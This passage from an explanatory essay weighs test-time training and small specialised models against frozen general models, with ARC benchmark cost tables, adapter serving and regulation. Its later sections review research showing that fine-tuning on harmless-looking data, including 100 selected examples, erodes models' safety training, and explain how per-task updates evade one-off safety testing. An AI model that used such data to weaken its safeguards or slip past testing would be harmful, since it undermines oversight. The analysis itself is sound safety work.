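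In the stream, unlike on a support desk, every input also carries a label that identifies its task, and every answer is either right or wrong. When the stream served two users, each with their own 25 tasks, the adapter's saving on new tasks rose to 40%, with no further gain at four users. But on a support desk, two users might correct the same reply in opposite directions.

Avoiding weight updates doesn't remove the problem of deciding what to keep, because notes can deteriorate too. Lenton and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that a memory the model keeps rewriting helps at first and then gets worse over a stream of ARC-style tasks. Lenton and colleagues also cite Luo and colleagues (2026), who found severe forgetting when reinforcement learning continued through a sequence of tasks.

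### Splitting the job into scoped parts

Supporters of small, task-specific models can reply that hardly anyone needs to train a model on the whole of an ill-defined job. For example, a company can divide answering customer support messages into smaller tasks: sort the message by topic, find the order, check whether the refund policy applies, draft the reply and compare its facts with the order record. Most of these tasks have a definite test of success, and a small model could learn to sort messages from a few hundred examples.

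Many organisations would sensibly proceed this way, and one of Banwait's experiments shows how much it can help. With only screenshots, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up all its actions on a difficult LS20 level. When Banwait also explained what each object was and how the mechanics worked, the model cleared the level in six actions. This was a small diagnostic test, but it fits the general argument that a hard problem can become easy once it is scoped. Clear rules aren't always enough, though, as *DiG-bench* includes one game that Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't beat even when given the true rules.

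The briefing contained the hard part of the work. Banwait then tried to produce briefings automatically, using hand-written code with no learned weights. On 23 games not used to design it, the code measured shapes and positions perfectly, but its guesses about objects' purposes were right only 6% to 50% of the time. Banwait's system therefore presents those guesses to a language model as hypotheses, each with a quick action to test it. The leading ARC-AGI-3 systems whose methods are known also rely on a broadly pretrained model to identify what matters in a game. ARC's designers also help by dividing each game into levels that introduce its mechanics gradually.

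In Continual-ARC, people provided expert guidance that set out how to divide the work. GLM and GPT-6 Luna saved far more once they had this guidance, but Qwen3.5-9B, playing alone with the same guidance, saved nothing measurable. Dividing a job well takes knowledge of the job, and following the division also takes some general ability. The company can get that knowledge from its managers or a large model, but not from a network trained only on sorted support messages.

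A system may also do well on each part and still fail at the whole task. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five succeed only 77% of the time. Better sorting won't satisfy customers who are angry about the refund policy itself. Dividing the task also doesn't settle when a late birthday present deserves an exception, so somebody still has to decide that.

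Splitting the job also weakens the case for test-time training (TTT), because once the company has defined its sorting task, it can fine-tune a model in advance, as with the invoices in the first section. TTT is more useful when a new scoped task appears without warning. If a product recall begins on Monday, agents might write twenty good replies by noon and face a thousand similar messages by evening. A model could train on those twenty replies that afternoon, but only if the company had already recognized the recall messages as a new task and decided what it owed those customers.

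## What it costs to train on every task, and what it changes about safety testing

Training a model on twenty recall replies takes computing time that a frozen model doesn't need, and the company has to pay for it again at the next recall. Earlier training is different, because a developer pays for it once. If that training costs F, and adapting to one task and answering it costs c, then T tasks cost

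F + T × c

As T grows, the share of F that each task has to carry shrinks towards zero, but c stays the same.

### Computing time per task

*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* reports c in detail for two small networks. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck gave each puzzle one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They showed the network 15,300 training pairs per puzzle under the smaller TTT budget and 300,300 under the larger one.

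| Network and TTT budget | GPU-hours for 400 puzzles | Time per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VARC, smaller | 12.5 to 18.3 | 112 to 164 seconds |
| VARC, larger | 191 to 198 | 29 to 30 minutes |
| TRM, smaller | 9.8 to 13.7 | 88 to 123 seconds |
| TRM, larger | 149 to 153 | 22 to 23 minutes |

The lower figure in each range is for 51 variants of the puzzle, and the higher figure is for 1,001. VARC makes ten predictions per variant before voting, which probably accounts for most of the extra minute.

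VARC's earlier training took between 87 and 309 GPU-hours. The smallest run, at 87 GPU-hours, used as much compute as TTT on about 2,800 puzzles at the smaller budget, or about 180 at the larger one. After that run, VARC scored about as well with the smaller TTT budget as it did without it at the larger budget. This saves nearly 27 minutes per puzzle, so the earlier training reduces total compute after about 195 puzzles.

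Hu and colleagues report that VARC takes 70 seconds for 100 passes at 0.7 seconds each, the same amount of training as the smaller budget. They used an H100, which is faster than an A100, so their figure is consistent with the 112 seconds. CompressARC's 20 minutes per puzzle isn't directly comparable with either figure because it was measured on a consumer graphics card, but it shows that even a network with 76,000 weights can take a long time to train.

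### Prices in dollars

Prices for frozen models have fallen quickly. In a 2025 price list from ARC Prize, OpenAI's o3-preview cost $200 per task on ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026, a frozen reasoning model scored higher for two cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The table compares these prices with those that Chollet and colleagues give for ARC-AGI-2, and with Vakde's cost per puzzle (67 cents for a whole run, divided by 400 puzzles).

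| System | Weights during the test | Score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | |
| Vakde's transformer | Updated | 44% (public) | $0.0017 |
| o3-preview, low setting | Frozen | 75.7% (semi-private) | $200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Frozen | 89.0% (semi-private) | $0.02 |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | |
| NVARC | Updated | 24.03% (private) | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Frozen | 31% | $0.81 |
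| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Frozen | 54% | $31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Frozen | 61.4% (semi-private) | $0.04 |

Vakde's price is by far the lowest, but it depends on having all the puzzles at once. Repeating the whole run for a single new puzzle would cost the full 67 cents and take an hour and a half.

NVARC's 20 cents is probably the price of the whole session divided by the number of puzzles. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes a limit of $50 for 120 tasks in the offline contest, or 42 cents each. But according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, one run covers both hidden sets, 240 tasks in all, which lowers the limit to 21 cents each. Any entry that used its full twelve hours on the four graphics cards would cost about the same, whether or not it changed its weights. On those equal terms, the frozen reasoning models that Nguyen and Trinh ran did better than NVARC.

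DeepSeek's model scored more than twice as high as NVARC at a fifth of the price. The comparison is fair for a customer because the two hidden sets are about equally hard. It is weaker as a comparison of methods because NVARC is months older and its figure is the cost of computing time, whereas DeepSeek's is a price the seller can set above or below its own costs. Neither figure shows how much the developers spent on earlier training.

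VARC has no published dollar price. Assuming for illustration that an A100 costs $2 an hour, the smaller budget comes to between 6 and 9 cents per puzzle and the larger one to almost a dollar. Small networks that train on each puzzle used to be much cheaper than frozen reasoning models, but VARC no longer is on ARC-AGI-1.

### When a specialised model is cheaper

Most companies don't have a new task every time, so a better comparison for them is a small model trained once against a general model called through the internet. Let F be the cost of building and testing the small model, s its running cost per answer, and g the price of an answer from the general model. If both are equally accurate, the small model is cheaper once the number of answers n satisfies

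n > F / (g − s)

If s is as large as g, it never is.

Two of the models covered by Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) provide example values for the price g. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. Suppose a support message takes 1,500 input tokens, including instructions, and 100 output tokens. Each message costs 0.4 cents with Sol and 1.6 cents with Astra. If the small model costs $2,000 to build and 0.02 cents per message to run, it has to handle about 526,000 messages before it becomes cheaper than Sol, or about 127,000 before it becomes cheaper than Astra.

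Accuracy can matter more than any of these prices. If the small model makes one more mistake per hundred messages, and each mistake costs $1 to fix, that adds an average of one cent to the cost of each message. The small model then never becomes cheaper than Sol, and becomes cheaper than Astra only after about 345,000 messages.

Falling prices for general models also mean the small model takes longer to pay for itself. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra on its index at about 15% of the cost per task. Suppose a company builds the $2,000 model, and after 200,000 messages a general model as good as Sol appears at 15% of Sol's price. The company has saved $760 by then. At the new price, the small model saves only 0.04 cents per message, so the company needs another 3.1 million messages to recover the remaining $1,240.

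The $2,000 may be optimistic too. Chollet and colleagues describe collecting domain knowledge and building verifiers as relatively expensive, specialised work. A small model can still be worth having for other reasons, such as when messages must stay on site.

With test-time training, the company pays for an update on each new task. If the update costs u and the adapted model then gives m answers, the training is worthwhile only if

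m × (g − s) > u

and the total saving over all the tasks must also cover F. An ARC puzzle usually needs only one or two answers. At the assumed rental price, VARC's update costs at least 6 cents, while DeepSeek's model charges 2 cents for the whole puzzle, so TTT loses even if VARC's answers cost nothing.

The product recall looks more promising because one update serves a thousand messages. At the same running costs as before, those messages save only $3.80 compared with Sol, or $15.80 compared with Astra. The computing time for the update might cost a few cents, but if someone has to spend an extra hour checking the trained model, at $40, the company needs about 10,500 messages before training becomes cheaper than using Sol, and about 2,500 for Astra.

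Training could save money because the model would no longer have to read the twenty replies again with each message. If they come to 4,000 tokens, reading them with Astra costs 3.2 cents. But the company can also let the provider cache them, which means storing the model's intermediate results for text it has already read. Cached input for Astra costs $0.40 per million tokens, so the same replies would cost 0.16 cents, a 95% saving without any training.

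### Serving many sets of weights

A provider with a frozen model can keep one copy in memory and use it for everybody, which is impossible if every customer has a fully retrained model. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand copies would take up about 16 terabytes. Loading each copy when its owner sends a message would be slow. The provider would also lose batching, in which a graphics processor reads the weights once and applies them to many customers' inputs together.

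Adapters solve most of this. For a customer u, a layer with an adapter computes

y = W x + B_u (A_u x)

where x is the layer's input, W is the large matrix that all customers share, and A_u and B_u are the two thin matrices that belong to this customer. The processor can still do the expensive part, W x, for everyone at once. An adapter with 40 million weights takes 80 megabytes, so a thousand of them fit in 80 gigabytes. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps adapters in a computer's ordinary memory and copies them to the graphics processor when a request needs them. This lets a single processor serve thousands of adapters.

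Making the adapters is the harder part. Training needs a backward pass through the network to compute the gradients. This pass takes roughly twice as much computation as reading the same text, and it needs memory for the intermediate results. An update also makes the customer's cached text out of date, because the stored results were computed with the old weights.

Very small networks don't need adapters. A full copy of VARC, which has 18 million weights, takes about 36 megabytes, less than half the size of the adapter in the example.

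### Testing a model that will change

Developers usually run their safety tests on one set of weights and then release those weights. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a 2025 forum post, argues that AI safety researchers have focused too much on this arrangement. The post asks what it would mean for a model that constantly updates its weights to be safe. It suggests that people might have to align such a model by interacting with it, much as they raise children, but it doesn't offer a safety test.

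The difficulty of safety testing depends on how long the updates last. If the model starts each task from the same weights, a tester can examine the whole procedure by choosing some tasks, letting the model train on each one, and testing the results. But if a tester does this for 300 randomly chosen tasks and finds nothing unsafe, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a test this size would miss such a rate about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A service that makes 100,000 updates a day could then produce up to 1,000 unsafe models daily. Testing on random tasks also provides little evidence about what happens when a user chooses training examples to cause a failure.

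If the updates accumulate, the model being tested keeps changing, because each update starts from weights that earlier tasks have already changed. The provider could repeat the safety tests after every update, but this would be expensive. Two hundred test questions with 300-token answers come to 60,000 tokens, or 60 cents at Sol's output price. That is about ten times the assumed cost of VARC's shorter update, though a small language model would answer the questions more cheaply.

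A system's behaviour can still change when its weights are frozen. Frieder's agents act differently once their files of rules and scripts fill up. A frozen assistant with a long memory may also drift from the behaviour its developer tested, though its files are easier to inspect and correct than weights.

### Whether harmless training weakens safety training

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, one such dataset, the rate rose from under 1% to about 16% for a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, and from about 5.5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The increase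 tended to be larger with high learning rates and small batches. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the increase but didn't eliminate it.

Training on a small dataset can be enough to make a model comply with more harmful requests. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson looked for harmless examples whose effect on the model resembled that of harmful ones. After training on 100 of these, the same Llama model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, versus less than 20% after training on randomly chosen ones. Lists and mathematics questions were common among the damaging examples, so someone checking the data for offensive content wouldn't find them.

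These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on chat models that are now old, so the percentages don't carry over to test-time training on a current model. But both methods take a few gradient steps on a small, narrow dataset. Akyürek and colleagues trained in batches of two, and the 100 damaging examples are fewer than the practice tasks three ARC pairs can produce. It is reasonable to expect TTT on a chat model to cause some loss of safety training, but the ARC results can't show how much, because they measure only whether the grids are right.

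Discarding the update after each task limits the harm to that task. A provider can also send only the scoped task to the adapted model and everything else to the original. In the product recall, the adapted model would draft replies about the recall, and the original model, which the developer had tested, would answer unrelated requests from customers.

### Rules based on training compute

Some AI laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. VARC's earlier training took 4.8 hours on eight H100s, according to Hu and colleagues. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the usual number format, so the total is at most

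8 × 4.8 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.4 × 10^20

The threshold is about 70,000 times higher. Adapting VARC to a million puzzles, at 70 seconds each, would add at most 7 × 10^22, and the total would still be far below the threshold.

Puzzle solvers don't need to be regulated as systemic risks, but *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* warns that the same line of research will lead to a small general model. The post gave about a 75% chance that, by February 2026, someone would release a model as good with language as GPT-4 but with a tenth or a hundredth of its weights, without starting from a pretrained transformer. Its main evidence was HRM's score on ARC with 27 million weights and the human brain, which learns continuously on about as much power as a light bulb. If such a model could be trained with little compute, a threshold of 10^25 operations might never apply to it.

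Commenters on the post were mostly sceptical. One pointed out that HRM was about the same size as the board-game system AlphaZero, so a narrow system of that size was not new. Another doubted that so few weights could hold much knowledge of the world, and noted that the brain has around 100 trillion connections. A prediction market on the forecast stood at 12% and later at 9%. The small networks that have since beaten HRM on ARC, such as VARC and TraceViT, still produce only coloured grids.

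A large pretrained model's original training still counts toward the threshold if the model uses TTT, but the rules leave a gap for later updates. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. A TTT update takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it would first have to know what the model can do.

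Thresholds based on training compute also don't account for what a frozen model gains from longer reasoning. In ARC Prize's tests, DeepSeek's model scored 46.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its low reasoning setting and 61.4% at its highest, with the same weights and training compute. To measure ability, a regulator would have to test the whole system as people use it, including any updates and the amount of reasoning.

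Supporters of small models can reply that a network trained from scratch on one task often has fewer abilities to misuse. VARC, for example, can't write a fraudulent email, because it wasn't trained on text and can output only colours. The argument doesn't apply to a pretrained language model with a narrow adapter. Its other abilities may be harder to bring out while the adapter is active, but most of the knowledge is still in the shared weights. A narrow model can also be dangerous at its one task, as a small network trained only to design toxic molecules would be.
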